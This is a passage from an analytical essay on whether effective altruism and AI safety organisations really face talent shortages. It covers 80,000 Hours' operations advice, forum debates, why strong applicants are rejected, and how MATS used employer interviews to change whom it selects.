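However, demand for administrators fell slightly, which is odd if organisations needed more support of every kind. Some leaders may have started using "operations" for work they would have called "administration" a year earlier. Most likely, the need did grow and the article made the growth look larger than it was.

### Relief by 2020

In July 2019, operations was still second among the needs of leaders' own organisations, behind generalist researchers. It received 8.9% of all their answers, down from about 11% in 2018 but above the 6% of 2017, so the shortage had eased slightly at most.

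80,000 Hours later reported a clearer change in a note at the top of the article, which it had lightly edited in 2020. It credited "this post and other efforts" with making more people in the movement interested in operations. Hiring from outside the movement also seemed easier than before. Several recent hiring rounds had succeeded, fewer jobs were open, and competition for them had increased. 80,000 Hours still considered operations a promising path and expected the need to persist as the movement grew.

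The note is unusually direct evidence, because advisers rarely name their own advice as a cause of a change in hiring. But it is 80,000 Hours' assessment of its own work, and it includes no applicant numbers or list of the other efforts. If employers had become more willing to hire outsiders, they would have had more candidates whether or not anyone read the article.

People who hired operations staff gave some support to the idea that publicising the shortage ended it. In February 2021, Bernath, Fukui, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) answered questions on the forum in *AMA: We Work in Operations at EA-aligned organizations*. Martin Fukui, assistant director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, had heard from operations staff at a 2019 conference that the need had fallen. He wrote that a large influx of applicants seemed to have followed the article and filled most of the posts. Marisa Jurczyk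 of Rethink Charity had met people seeking operations work at recent conferences, and reported that almost all who kept looking found it within about six months. 80,000 Hours thought that finding operations staff had become a bit easier but was still difficult.

80,000 Hours also dropped operations from its priority paths. It said that the shortage had eased and that the list already included working at effective altruist organisations, which covered operations. It did not want to list research posts at those organisations separately either, though they were another big bottleneck. The removal is therefore weak evidence that the shortage had ended, since the overlap would have been a reason to drop operations even if the shortage had continued.

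### The argument of January 2022

In January 2022, someone who worked in policy, posting as anonymous ea, asked the forum whether the note was wrong. Senior people at at least three organisations had given the poster the impression that the shortage was worse than ever, and that some valuable projects had not started because nobody could run them.

Anya Hunt, who worked in hiring at Open Philanthropy, agreed that the need was urgent. Over the previous year, people in the movement had asked her to recommend candidates for operations more often than for any other kind of role. She could name more than ten organisations or projects that had recently suggested they were struggling to hire skilled operations people who shared their aims. She thought the need had grown as mature organisations expanded and new projects tried to get started. Open Philanthropy itself was hiring for almost every operations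 function.

Abraham Rowe, director of operations at Rethink Priorities, had hired operations staff both while 80,000 Hours listed the path as a priority and afterwards, and had never perceived a shortage. He received perhaps 50 applications worth at least a look for a job in about 2018, and by 2022 he regularly received more than 100. The number of highly skilled candidates in a round had risen from two or three to about ten, though the rounds were at two different organisations. He and several others in operations had been surprised when 80,000 Hours made the path a priority. After reading the other replies, Rowe added that unmet demand was probably higher than he had suggested.

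A third commenter, CarolineJ, who had worked in operations at the Center for Human-Compatible AI for two years, scored the need for each job from 0 (too many people) to 10 (an organisation would pay a $20,000 bonus to hire someone). Personal assistants and chiefs of staff scored 9, managers 8, and chief operating officers and project managers 7. Junior project managers scored 5, because plenty of bright students were eager to help.

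80,000 Hours replied that the shortage had eased a bit by early 2020 and might recently have become worse again. It said it would consider changing the note and would ideally survey leaders again to check. The anonymous questioner urged it to run the survey that year, and wondered whether early 2020 had been the exception. The questioner added that five of the nine priority paths had "research" in their titles and none conveyed the value of operations.

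Meanwhile, the old note was still discouraging people. A mid-career operations worker who wanted to join the movement wrote that reading it had been somewhat disappointing. 80,000 Hours has since replaced the note, and the article now recommends operations work on the grounds that the growth in funding in 2021 and 2022 means organisations need more people to run and expand projects. For at least part of the time before this update, readers were getting outdated advice suited to the job market of 2020, and this kind of delay can produce a cobweb cycle.

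### Why the accounts differed

The simplest explanation is that the article and other efforts brought in applicants, and that demand then outgrew the supply when more money arrived. The dates fit, since Fukui described an influx after 2018, the shortage had eased by 2020 according to the note, and Hunt saw the need grow during 2021, when the movement's committed funds were rising fast. But the evidence is mostly impressions, and no one published the number of applicants and vacancies at the same organisations in 2017, 2020 and 2022, which would be needed to distinguish a rise in supply from a fall in demand.

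Hunt and Rowe disagreed about the same month partly because they were talking about different jobs. The questioner later said that the "severe" shortage was mainly of people who could be executive directors of organisations focused on the long-term future, but also thought that committed people with operations skills who might grow into such posts were scarce. Rowe found it odd to call this operations. He had little trouble finding very good junior staff, especially if he was willing to train them, and readily believed that founders and executives were much harder to find.

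Others objected to the category itself. One forum commenter said they had never seen anyone use "operations" consistently. They thought the word covered skills that barely overlapped, and often meant highly skilled work for which employers hoped to find someone content with little autonomy and comparatively low pay. Another writer complained that people confused operations with personal assistance, and that the 2018 article left out standard ideas from operations management, such as the flow of resources. 80,000 Hours itself had listed finance, events, recruitment, office design and executive assistance under operations, and said that they called for different strengths. A bookkeeper and a chief operating officer can't usually do each other's jobs, so a hundred applications for a junior post don't help an organisation that lacks someone to run it.

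This objection seems right. The 2018 campaign could persuade people to apply for operations jobs within months, but it couldn't give them ten years' experience. Some new staff did rise quickly. 80,000 Hours named four who had reached positions of major responsibility, including two who headed organisations, and CarolineJ thought a graduate could become a capable project manager after two years of junior work. On that estimate, people who entered in 2018 and 2019 should have been ready by 2021, yet CarolineJ still scored the need for project managers at 7. Demand may have grown faster than the supply of capable managers, or too few of the new staff may have stayed. One participant in the 2021 discussion had heard complaints that turnover was high because senior posts were stressful and junior ones could be dull.

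Rowe attributed this to pay and location. Everyone he had hired worked remotely, whereas most of the organisations that commenters described as struggling seemed to be hiring only in the San Francisco Bay Area, where living costs were very high and operations jobs paid much less than technical ones. A remote employer could recruit almost anywhere and offer a good salary by local standards. Another commenter suggested that groups working on animals might find hiring easier because they could draw on a larger movement, and Rowe accepted that Rethink Priorities benefited from covering many subjects.

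Location probably explains part of the difference between employers, but it doesn't explain the change over time well. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is in Berkeley, yet in 2021 Fukui thought plenty of qualified people were applying for operations posts. The Bay Area was expensive in 2018, 2020 and 2022, so its cost cannot explain why hiring became easier and then harder. Pay is harder to rule out, because 80,000 Hours called for higher operations salaries in 2018 and CarolineJ was still calling for them, at least for chiefs of staff, in 2022. If employers had not raised pay enough to attract suitable people, they caused some of the shortage themselves.

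The content of the jobs may also have mattered. An anonymous manager with about nine years' experience had been approached many times about senior operations posts but had not applied for many of them. The manager said that some job descriptions consisted largely of tasks the existing leaders did not want to do, and that one hiring manager did not want a non-technical person involved in the biggest strategic decisions. A person who helped hire for such posts replied that every job includes some repetitive work, and that newcomers often have strong opinions that make little sense in context. Both may have been right about the cases they knew. But even a widely publicised shortage is unlikely to attract many applicants to a job that requires an experienced executive to do routine work and accept being overruled.

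### Senior operations staff in 2026

By 2026 the reported shortage was mostly of senior people. Newcomers had gained ways to train. The EA Forum carried notices for an operations fellowship in 2023 and newly certified operations managers in 2024, but a certificate is of limited help to an organisation that wants someone who has already managed a finance team through rapid growth.

One account of this shortage came from a small interview project in 2026. Its organisers approached about 20 AI safety organisations and reported on seven interviews and one written response. Several interviewees said that motivated junior candidates were plentiful, but that the field lacked senior professionals with years of judgement in operations, management or policy. Someone who matched candidates to jobs said about half the roles they filled in a year were close to operations. But one small research organisation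 said hiring operations staff was not among its main problems, because it had filled its latest vacancy through a personal referral. The organisers were trying to move into this kind of work themselves, and acknowledged that this inclined them to see a gap.

The 2018 dispute about outsiders also continued in a slightly different form. Several interviewees thought a capable senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most of these jobs within weeks. A reader who had run an AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand was very sceptical that newcomers could do this without a lot of individual mentoring. *Why it’s so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA* agrees with the interviewees, and recommends that organisations first choose experienced managers, then check that they care about the mission, and then give them time to learn.

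Employers outside AI safety were recruiting too. In August 2026 GiveWell (2026) advertised posts in grants administration, recruitment, technology and the offices of its two most senior executives, and hoped to hire several people for many of them. The jobs were remote, but only within the United States. During *AMA with GiveWell's Chief Operations Officer*, a reader asked why GiveWell, which already had staff abroad, had ruled out applicants from other countries. The vacancies show that demand continued, but not that GiveWell had trouble filling them.

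One response to the interview project casts doubt on even the narrower claim that senior people are scarce. A reader who runs a careers bootcamp was surprised by the claim, because the bootcamp attracted fairly large numbers of accomplished professionals who wanted to change fields, many of them generalists interested in AI safety. The reader asked to be introduced to the employers who could not find such people.

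## How can employers report a shortage while strong applicants are rejected?

Applicants had noticed this mismatch years earlier. *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, published under a pseudonym in February 2019, describes applying for 20 positions in effective altruism over twelve months without getting an offer. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. The positions were in research, grantmaking, operations and movement building, and none was in global health or animal welfare.

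The hours the writer listed add up to 298, or about seven and a half working weeks. The writer was paid in only four of the 20 processes. The writer withdrew from three of the 20, one employer hired nobody and another never replied, so not all of them ended in rejection. In five cases the writer reached what was, or seemed to be, the last stage.

Several of the jobs were in operations, which leaders surveyed in June 2018 had ranked among their greatest needs. Around that time, the Centre for Effective Altruism rejected the writer for an operations job, and the Future of Humanity Institute rejected them for two project manager posts.

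A run of failures like this needs no special explanation. Excluding the three withdrawals and the post nobody got leaves 16 applications. If each had an independent 10% chance of success, an applicant would end the year with nothing 19% of the time. With a 5% chance, that rises to 44%. But the chances were probably not independent. In *Applying to EA orgs?* (2025), Ben Williamson, who directs recruitment at the charity incubator AIM, observed that hiring managers at different organisations often reach similar judgements of the same person. Some applicants therefore pass the early stages at every organisation but are always rejected in the late ones.

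The post is good evidence that these jobs were competitive and took a lot of time to pursue. It cannot show that employers chose badly, because the writer doesn't say whom they hired instead. People who find work quickly also have less reason to write such a post. One commenter who had applied in the same year was rejected by Open Philanthropy but got into a Future of Humanity Institute research programme that the writer had spent 50 hours applying to without success.

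### An employer's account of the same year

Open Philanthropy had called hiring a major priority for 2018, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*. It had plenty of money and advertised widely for research analysts, including on the 80,000 Hours podcast. These were generalist posts, the kind leaders had most often said their own organisations needed in 2017. Muehlhauser (2019) described the recruitment in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*.

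| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| All applicants | Unpublished |
| Very strong résumé and apparent commitment to the mission | More than 100 |
| Best performers on the work tests | 58 |
| Invited to a three-month paid trial | 17 |
| Took part in the trial | 12 |
| Hired | 5, one of them without a trial |

Muehlhauser concluded that the supply of talent was strong but Open Philanthropy's ability to "assess and deploy" it was weak. Much of the work was new, so the organisation had no finished examples to show people and few training materials, and he thought producing these could take years. He suspected that several of the people it rejected could excel there later. Open Philanthropy also planned to try out far fewer people a year, partly because the trial had been more stressful for participants than it had realised.

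This is better evidence than an applicant's account, because employers seldom admit that they could not use good candidates. It doesn't show how many of the hundred would have done the job well. Open Philanthropy was also hiring for unusually ill-defined work, so an organisation with an established routine might have been able to use more of the candidates.

### Why a vacancy and a queue can coexist

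An employer may want a combination of qualities that few people have, even if each is fairly common. Suppose 500 people apply for a senior post. A fifth have managed a team, a tenth know AI safety well, and a tenth have good strategic judgement. If these qualities are unrelated, only about one applicant will have all three. Real employers describe this problem. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), based on interviews with 18 career changers and seven organisation leaders and recruiters, mentions 670 applications for a single special projects post and reports that posts in the field stay open for months. One organisation found that people with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

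Applicants can't easily tell whether they have the right combination. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a count of AI safety vacancies taken from employers' own hiring systems, found that only 11 of 69 stated a minimum amount of experience, with a median of four years. Employers may also ask for too much. In a discussion of *Thank you for your time*, a 2024 study of job seekers, someone who had overseen several failed hiring searches blamed overly specific requirements and the salary on offer.

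Organisations can turn away people who meet every requirement because they have too few staff to supervise them. In its October 2018 follow-up to the survey figures on recent hires, 80,000 Hours noted that the groups it had surveyed each had fewer than 30 people and had hired perhaps 30 to 50 between them in the previous year. The usual advice to new projects is to hire slowly, which 80,000 Hours had done since hearing it at Y Combinator, a program for startups. An organisation that hires slowly has only a few places a year, however many good people apply. In interviews in late 2025, MATS found the same limit in technical AI safety, where senior researchers can mentor only a few juniors each.

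Selection is also unreliable. Even after three work tests and an interview, Open Philanthropy usually could not judge who would suit the job until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser thought one of the tests may have given too much credit to people who already knew certain ideas. Employers with less time probably do worse. In 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant* (2026), someone with 500 applications to review was certain that some of the dull ones came from people who deserved an interview.

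Employers make hiring harder for applicants when they fear a bad hire more than a vacancy. 80,000 Hours argued in 2018 that one disgruntled employee can temporarily undo the work of several good ones. By 2026 some AI safety employers said outright that they would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. One senior candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. This caution is reasonable for a group of ten people, but leaving a post empty also does harm, and an employer who believes that the next few years are critical should treat an eight-month delay as a serious loss.

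Pay and location mainly explain why suitable people never apply, rather than why employers reject those who do. Visas, however, can also stop people who do apply. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's applicants, and 30% of the 58 who did best on its tests, would have needed one. In 2018 the organisation found visas fairly difficult to get. The applicant who wrote the 2019 post dropped one application for the same reason.

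Raising pay to attract one more person can cost much more than that person's salary. 80,000 Hours gave the example of an organisation with ten staff on equal pay that raises salaries by 10% to make an extra hire. If the staff each earn $100,000, the new hire costs $110,000 and the raises for existing staff cost another $100,000, for a total of $210,000. The example assumes that fairness requires giving everyone the same rise.

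Finally, leaders may wish for certain people without having a vacancy for them, as some may have done when they called for policy experts in 2018. But some stated needs do lead to a search. De Santis reports in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* that 80,000 Hours' headhunters ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in a single quarter. They had helped to place more than 40 people since 2025. Employers may have filled other posts by other means, so the difference between searches and placements doesn't measure how many posts stayed empty.

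### How a team can need ten people and hire none

In the comments on the 2024 MATS interviews that yams, Jones and colleagues published, one co-author put a number on absorption capacity, estimating that each manager creates room for five to ten more "Iterators", or fast experimenters.

Suppose a team has one manager, who supervises eight researchers and has no time for a ninth. The team has enough promising experiments for ten more people, so its leader truthfully reports in a survey that it needs ten more researchers. Even if a thousand excellent researchers then apply, the team can't hire any of them.

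One new manager would let the team hire five to ten researchers. If a manager can take only five, the team needs two new managers to hire all ten. It could also promote one of its own eight researchers. That would free one place under the existing manager and add five to ten under the new one, making room for six to eleven hires. However, the team would lose some of the promoted person's research, and a good researcher might not make a good manager.

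The MATS commenter estimated that a manager is responsible for roughly half of a team's output. By that estimate, a manager of five to ten people is worth 2.5 to 5 researchers, if the team could not have hired those people without the manager. The survey answer of ten would still encourage readers to train as researchers, adding to the thousand already waiting.

### What 80,000 Hours told its readers

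According to the October 2018 follow-up, an organisation might report a talent shortage without planning to hire many people soon, and it might keep a high bar even if trouble hiring was holding it back. If an organisation placed a high value on its last recruit, that might even be a reason to look elsewhere, since it could mean that almost nobody else was able to do the job. 80,000 Hours suggested considering larger employers, such as government agencies, that could take on many more people at once.

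One commenter on the follow-up explained much of the confusion by separating jobs according to how much supervision they require. The commenter said organisations would hire almost anyone who could already run a research group or manage operations, because such people need little supervision and may supervise others. Junior staff need a lot of supervision, so there would never be enough junior posts for all the talented candidates. The commenter worried about a 23-year-old management consultant who hears that the movement needs good people, gives up a promising career and then keeps applying for jobs without being hired.

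80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* corrected nine misconceptions and explained why people should think about specific skills. The more specific the need, the harder it is to fill, so a reported gap "may be evidence that most people can’t easily contribute". For most readers, this interpretation of a shortage is more accurate than the usual one, which treats it as an invitation.

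The article also explained why keen employers still reject most applicants. If a typical hiring round accepts 1% to 10%, an organisation three times keener than average would accept 3% to 30%. 80,000 Hours advised readers to test their fit in small ways, such as by applying or talking to people in the field, and to keep a backup plan and probably their current job. It added that some posts that would have been hard to fill two years earlier had recently drawn so many good applicants that employers could not tell the best ones apart. Leaders often described their needs for the next year, while someone choosing what to study should think five to twenty years ahead.

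Employers could report a shortage while rejecting strong applicants partly because of how "talent-constrained" was defined. 80,000 Hours and other organisations sometimes called an employer talent-constrained if a person who could get an important job there would help it more by taking the job than by donating. An employer with a thousand applicants for every post can meet this definition, because the definition concerns only the person who would be hired. A reader of the article's forum copy proposed using the term only when an employer offers competitive pay and still can't hire the people it needs reasonably easily. That is much closer to what most people would understand by the term, and it would have misled fewer of them.

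80,000 Hours thought that organisations might help applicants by publishing how many people applied for each job. Another reader objected that Walmart accepted about 2.6% of applicants in Washington, DC, and nobody would conclude that its jobs demanded rare talent. Describing the median applicant doesn't help either if the top ten all have 15 years' experience. The reader was right that such ratios don't measure quality, but knowing them would at least have led the 2019 writer to expect a long search. A third reader made the better suggestion that employers publish what distinguished their best applicants from the rest.

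### The job board manager's answer

In February 2026, Nick (2026) made the same complaint in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asking why organisations with money were not creating more jobs if their problems were so urgent. Every job on the board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants, many with elite credentials.

Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that applicants with great credentials often lacked the particular skills or familiarity with the field that a job required. He also distinguished between a problem needing more people and an organisation being able to manage them, and thought Nick underestimated how hard it is to coordinate a larger team.

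Nick accepted that an employer with 300 good applicants will choose whoever can start producing fastest with the least supervision. But he thought applicants in such a market could fairly find "we need more people" misleading. He contrasted this approach to hiring with that of technology companies during the pandemic, which expanded quickly and trained people who were not a perfect fit. He also asked why, if management was the limit, more money was not going into middle managers, onboarding and training.

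His conclusion follows from Barnes's answer. If one manager makes room for five researchers, advice and funding aimed at producing managers should come before another campaign to attract researchers. The comparison with technology companies is weaker. Another commenter, discussing Google's hiring, pointed out that a company with almost 50,000 staff can take more risk on each hire, and the same is true of supervision.

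Any new money would also have to buy experience that is scarce. Ula Zarosa, who had worked at charities including Rethink Priorities, replied that the movement had little experience of managing people or of expanding organisations while keeping them cost-effective. Some of the remedy needs only staff time, though, such as writing the guides and worked examples that Open Philanthropy lacked in 2018. Alex Parry instead blamed employers' criteria, saying that they often preferred candidates with a couple of years in effective altruism to people who had held more responsibility elsewhere. He was relying on conversations with mid-career applicants, who see only one side of a hiring decision. If he is right, employers could relieve some of the shortage of managers by changing these criteria, without new funding.

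Others in the discussion cared more about how organisations advertise. One commenter compared the movement to a restaurant that promotes a dish all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. Those who miss out may not come back, even though the dish was as good as advertised. Zarosa doubted that anyone could describe the odds accurately without deterring the few people employers need. But vague encouragement also hurts people like the parent of small children who wrote that they had little time for job hunting and wanted to know whether to bother.

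Another participant, Anaeli V., argued that if only a tenth as many people applied, the best of them would not be noticeably better or worse. A rough calculation suggests this is slightly overstated. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and an employer's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with it. On average, the top scorer among 50 applicants would be 1.1 standard deviations better than a typical applicant, and the top scorer among 500 would be 1.5 better. An employer might well want the extra 0.4 for a crucial post. But if each application takes four hours, that gain requires 1,800 hours from the other 450 applicants, and the employer pays for few of those hours.

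### What a job seeker should infer

When employers say "we need more people", they usually mean that work nobody is doing would be valuable. A reader can infer very little from this about their own chance of getting a job. To estimate that chance, they need to know whether there is a funded post, who would supervise the new person, how many people the employer hired last time and what those people could already do.

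People who have run a team or can work with little guidance should give more weight to employers' claim of a shortage, because they need less of the supervision that employers are short of. The claim still doesn't guarantee them a job, since some experienced people report being turned away. Recent graduates should treat it as weak evidence and look first for employers whose managers have time to supervise them, including employers outside the movement.

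Applying can still make sense. The applicant who wrote the 2019 post spent about 15 hours on each application. If each application has a one-in-twenty chance of success, an offer takes roughly 300 hours on average. Someone with a job could spread those hours over a year at six hours a week, but someone who has resigned to apply could run out of savings first.

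## How did interviews with employers change whom MATS selects and trains?

To address a talent shortage, MATS relies more on choosing whom to admit than on changing what it teaches. Its main program has usually lasted ten weeks, whereas learning to do useful AI safety research takes years, so it looks for applicants who have already done most of that learning. Its beliefs about what employers want therefore matter most in admissions.

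In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 people for 30 minutes to two hours each. They spoke to senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts, and promised them anonymity. The report that yams, Jones and colleagues published that May combines the answers, so readers can't tell how many people supported a particular finding. MATS began the project to check a common claim that AI safety was mainly short of research leaders, and found it only partly true. Mid-sized organisations were the main ones with this shortage, and even there people skills often mattered more than research insight.

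MATS described three types of researcher. An Iterator runs experiments quickly and uses each result to choose the next experiment. A Connector starts new research directions by linking theory with experiment. An Amplifier understands the research well enough to contribute, but is most useful as a manager or communicator who makes other people more productive.

| Setting | First need | Second need | Main reason |
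|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers | A backlog of experiments |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers | The founder usually supplies the ideas |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | More people and projects to manage |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors | Funders prefer established research directions |

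The last row has the weakest support. Funders said they saw plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on existing research directions, and MATS inferred that they would prefer Iterators. But a Connector can also write such a proposal. Academics also wanted Iterators most, though they rated Connectors more highly than the companies and small organisations did. MATS left governance organisations out of the ranking because it had too little data on them.

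### Three decisions

MATS announced that it would give more weight to Iterators when choosing fellows and avoid decisions that might select strongly against Amplifiers. For Connectors, it would treat its program as a residency rather than a bootcamp, offering regular contact with experienced researchers and placing less emphasis on early results.

These three decisions are more closely linked to a survey than anything in 80,000 Hours' career advice. MATS presented them as lessons from the interviews, and separately described what it had already planned, such as offering fewer optional seminars. But MATS favoured Iterators only partly because employers wanted them. It also thought they were easier to identify, train and place, which would have been a reason to favour them even if employers had wanted all three types equally. The promise about Amplifiers committed MATS to very little.

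### Objections to the ranking

One reader on the EA Forum said that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The comparison is a good one because, according to MATS, most small safety organisations grow around one Connector's ideas, so each has little use for a second. Their answers can't show how many more organisations the field would have if more people could start one. A co-author replied that MATS had deliberately said little about founding new organisations because the subject involved strategy for the whole field.

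A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally, objected that managers were the most important people the team was hiring. The team expected a lack of managers to limit its growth, but had struggled to fill the post because it wanted someone with research or engineering experience who was good at managing people and enthusiastic about its particular research. The co-author saw no contradiction, since each manager lets a team take on several researchers. Many interviewees had asked for something like 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

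In those proportions, a cohort of 120 fellows would include just under 100 Iterators, about 20 Amplifiers and two to four Connectors. Ranking Iterators first can therefore correctly reflect how many people employers want, even if managers are the most urgent hire. A training program needs to know both number and urgency, which the ranking does not separate.

The need for managers came up again when another reader suggested that a research area with 100 people would have little easy work left for more Iterators. The co-author thought each research direction could probably absorb more than 100 Iterators if there were enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money. This supports the view that Iterators are useful, but it is a stronger argument for training managers.

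The interviews were also a poor guide to future needs, because interviewees' predictions did not consistently agree. The co-author reminded a reader that today's teenagers would enter a different job market. This uncertainty matters less for MATS than for a university, because MATS fellows start looking for work much sooner.

### More Iterators

MATS was already moving towards empirical research when it interviewed employers. It chose its Winter 2023–24 cohort before it finished the interviews, and it described that cohort as the most dominated by empirical research up to then.

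The trend continued. In November 2025, MATS's Ryan Kidd wrote in the comments on his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* that MATS placed people mainly as Iterators. He said the share of fellows strongly inclined toward Connector work seemed to have fallen, though he thought their number had generally risen as the program grew. This would be expected if MATS had carried out its decision, but Kidd attributed the change in the cohorts to mentors shifting from theory to empirical research, which could have happened without the interviews.

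Mentors chose the fellows, so MATS could change the mix of fellows mostly by choosing different mentors. In 2025, each mentor still reviewed applications independently, looking mainly at research experience and answers to the mentor's own questions. Kidd told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that 275 people had applied to be mentors for one summer program. MATS consulted 30 advisers and rejected about 80% of the applicants.

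In the summer of 2026, MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS data, describes how the program narrowed about 2,200 applicants to roughly 120 offers. For empirical research, language models graded the applications and MATS combined the grades into a single score. Research skills counted for 50% of that score, technical ability for 35% and soft skills for 15%, according to a companion analysis, *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* These weights suit a program looking for Iterators.

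MATS may have overestimated how easy Iterators are to identify. The 2024 study had suggested that, of two people with the same score on a coding test, the faster one was the stronger Iterator. MATS used a standardised test called CodeSignal, and in three cohorts the scores predicted fairly well who got in. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. Among the people MATS admitted, however, scores were almost unrelated to their mentors' later ratings.

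This may be partly because most accepted applicants had scored well, so their scores varied little. But even the whole application explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. The analysis recommended giving CodeSignal less weight or dropping it.

People disagree about whether fellows have improved. A critic in the discussion of Kidd's essay thought the typical fellow had become steadily worse, and claimed that half of fellows could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd replied that mentors' ratings, job placements and CodeSignal scores had consistently risen. The unsigned analysis supports neither view, since mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over the four cohorts before the summer of 2026. The critic also suspected that many newer mentors wanted little besides machine learning skill. If so, their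 ratings would be weak evidence of whether fellows understood the risks.

### Few signs of Amplifiers before 2026

There is much less evidence that MATS made room for Amplifiers. In the summer of 2026 it still had no track for future managers, so Amplifiers had to apply through tracks such as empirical research, theory or policy. On the empirical track, machine learning engineering alone made up 17.5% of an applicant's score, more than all soft skills combined. If the parts of the score use the same scale, an applicant needed more than three extra points on soft skills to offset one point lost on research.

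Some mentors may have selected against applicants with better soft skills, which MATS had said it would avoid. Among mentors who measured what AI systems can do, these applicants were less likely to succeed, other scores being equal, though this result comes from a single cohort and could be chance. Mentors who worked on controlling and overseeing AI systems favoured both soft skills and software engineering.

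Kidd told Haimes that relatively few alumni had taken Amplifier jobs and that the field had no good way yet to train people for them. He still considered Amplifiers the easiest opportunity in field-building, because they were the main need of organisations with 10 to 30 staff. He compared the role to that of a technical program manager at a software company, who may write little code but has to understand the engineers' work. MATS had recently hired only 2% or 3% of applicants for its own operations jobs, but this surplus doesn't meet the need for Amplifiers, partly because most operations staff have too little research or engineering experience for the role as Kidd defined it.

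### Longer stays, for Connectors and everyone else

MATS's closest equivalent to a residency is its extension, in which some fellows continue their research after the main program. The extension predates the 2024 report, so only its growth could be a response to the interviews. From April to July 2024, MATS ran a four-month extension for 36 people. A year later, MATS reported that 75 of 98 researchers were staying on for six months. By 2026, it was advertising extensions of up to twelve months on its newest track.

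The longer extension should help Connectors, who often need years of reading and argument before they produce anything useful. But Iterators can stay on too, and MATS does not say that it added the time for Connectors. To get into the extension, fellows submit a research plan midway through the main program that explains which risk their work addresses and how it would help. A plan is a better test of a Connector than a finished paper would be, but a fellow with a new idea still has to justify it after about five weeks.

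MATS has also kept a theory track, and it considers the variety of research when it chooses mentors. One commenter on Kidd's essay nonetheless thought MATS had replaced mentors who worked on the real problems with mentors who worked on easy but useless ones. Interviews about hiring can't settle this disagreement over which research matters.

Haimes also asked whether the field was training paralegals when it needed lawyers. Kidd replied that the comparison was unfair because a good Iterator forms and tests original hypotheses. He added that the leading Connectors he spoke to had more ideas than they could pursue and wanted people to carry them out. The chief executive problem applies here too, because people who already run research groups are the least likely to want someone else's ideas.

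### The late-2025 interviews

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. He also covered governance, though with fewer interviews. Employers still strongly preferred Iterators for technical research, but most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more day-to-day experimental work. If they are right, a program that favours Iterators will suit the job market less well in 2027 than it did in 2024.

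Teichman also found that the shortage of senior supervisors had made organisations extremely selective. They looked for researchers who could set their own direction and contribute immediately. To avoid bad hires, they relied more on recommendations from respected colleagues who had worked with the candidate than on interviews or publications. In MATS's own admissions, the most informative references also came from people at AI safety organisations. Relying on such references favours applicants who already know people in the field.

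A fellowship can provide such a reference, because a mentor watches someone work for months. Employers disagreed about how long that should take. Some found three-month projects too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who did well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. One program can't easily offer both longer projects and short trials. An easier suggestion was for mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as independence and speed.

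Employers valued research taste, the ability to pick promising problems without constant guidance, perhaps more than any other skill, and found it the hardest to teach. MATS now assesses both research taste and technical implementation in applicants for empirical research. This matches what employers said, but MATS does not cite the interviews as its reason.

When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman answered that MATS had not explicitly assessed this. He thought the three types were still useful but that the emphasis seemed to be shifting, and he suggested looking again in two years. MATS could have begun a check by asking the organisations from 2024 which posts they had since filled, and with what kind of person. The second round of interviews shows what employers wanted in late 2025, but not whether they hired the kind of people they had asked for in 2024.

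### From founders to a new track

In his November 2025 essay, Kidd argued that AI safety gives founders and field-builders too little status and support compared with researchers. He wrote that mentor applications were growing by 50% a year and fellowship applications even faster, while the number of working researchers was growing by only 25% a year. At that rate, the field would be about six times larger after eight years. To grow 10 to 100 times larger in that time, as Kidd had in mind, it would need to grow by roughly 33% to 78% a year.

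These figures suggest that the field is slow to absorb people, but they don't show that a lack of founders is the cause, since too few supervisors in existing organisations would have the same effect. Kidd acknowledged the weaknesses of his case, calling it "a lot of hot takes" and pointing out that he was a founder himself. He argued more specifically that researchers usually get better pay and more respect than founders, and that the cautious, theory-minded people who worry most about AI are seldom the sort who start companies.

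Kidd also complained that 80,000 Hours publicised researchers more than founders and had only a thin article on founding organisations. Two months later, after talking to him, 80,000 Hours listed founders, field-builders and communicators among the people the field lacked. It also told readers that funding was available, especially for companies working on interpretability and security. This advice included an opinion that Kidd had labelled as weakly supported.

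The critic who doubted the quality of MATS fellows also wanted more founders, but only ones with a good strategic understanding of the field. Otherwise, the critic expected that young people who took the advice would end up making training environments for large AI companies. Kidd knew of only two such startups that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that he thought promoted safety. These figures suggest that few do outright harm, but they don't show how many of the 150 had achieved much.

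In 2026 MATS moved from two programs a year to three and began to describe its work as training "researchers and founders". Its first autumn program included a new Founding and Field-Building track. MATS justified the track by saying that difficulties with management and scaling were increasingly holding good organisations back. It said the field had more promising ideas than "general managers" to take charge of them, and was receiving money faster than it could use it.

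MATS cites no survey for these claims, but they are consistent with both rounds of interviews and with Kidd's essay. Since the claims, interviews and essay all come from the same organisation, the interviews very probably had some influence. Outsiders can't tell how much of the decision came from the interviews and how much from Kidd's own experience as a founder.

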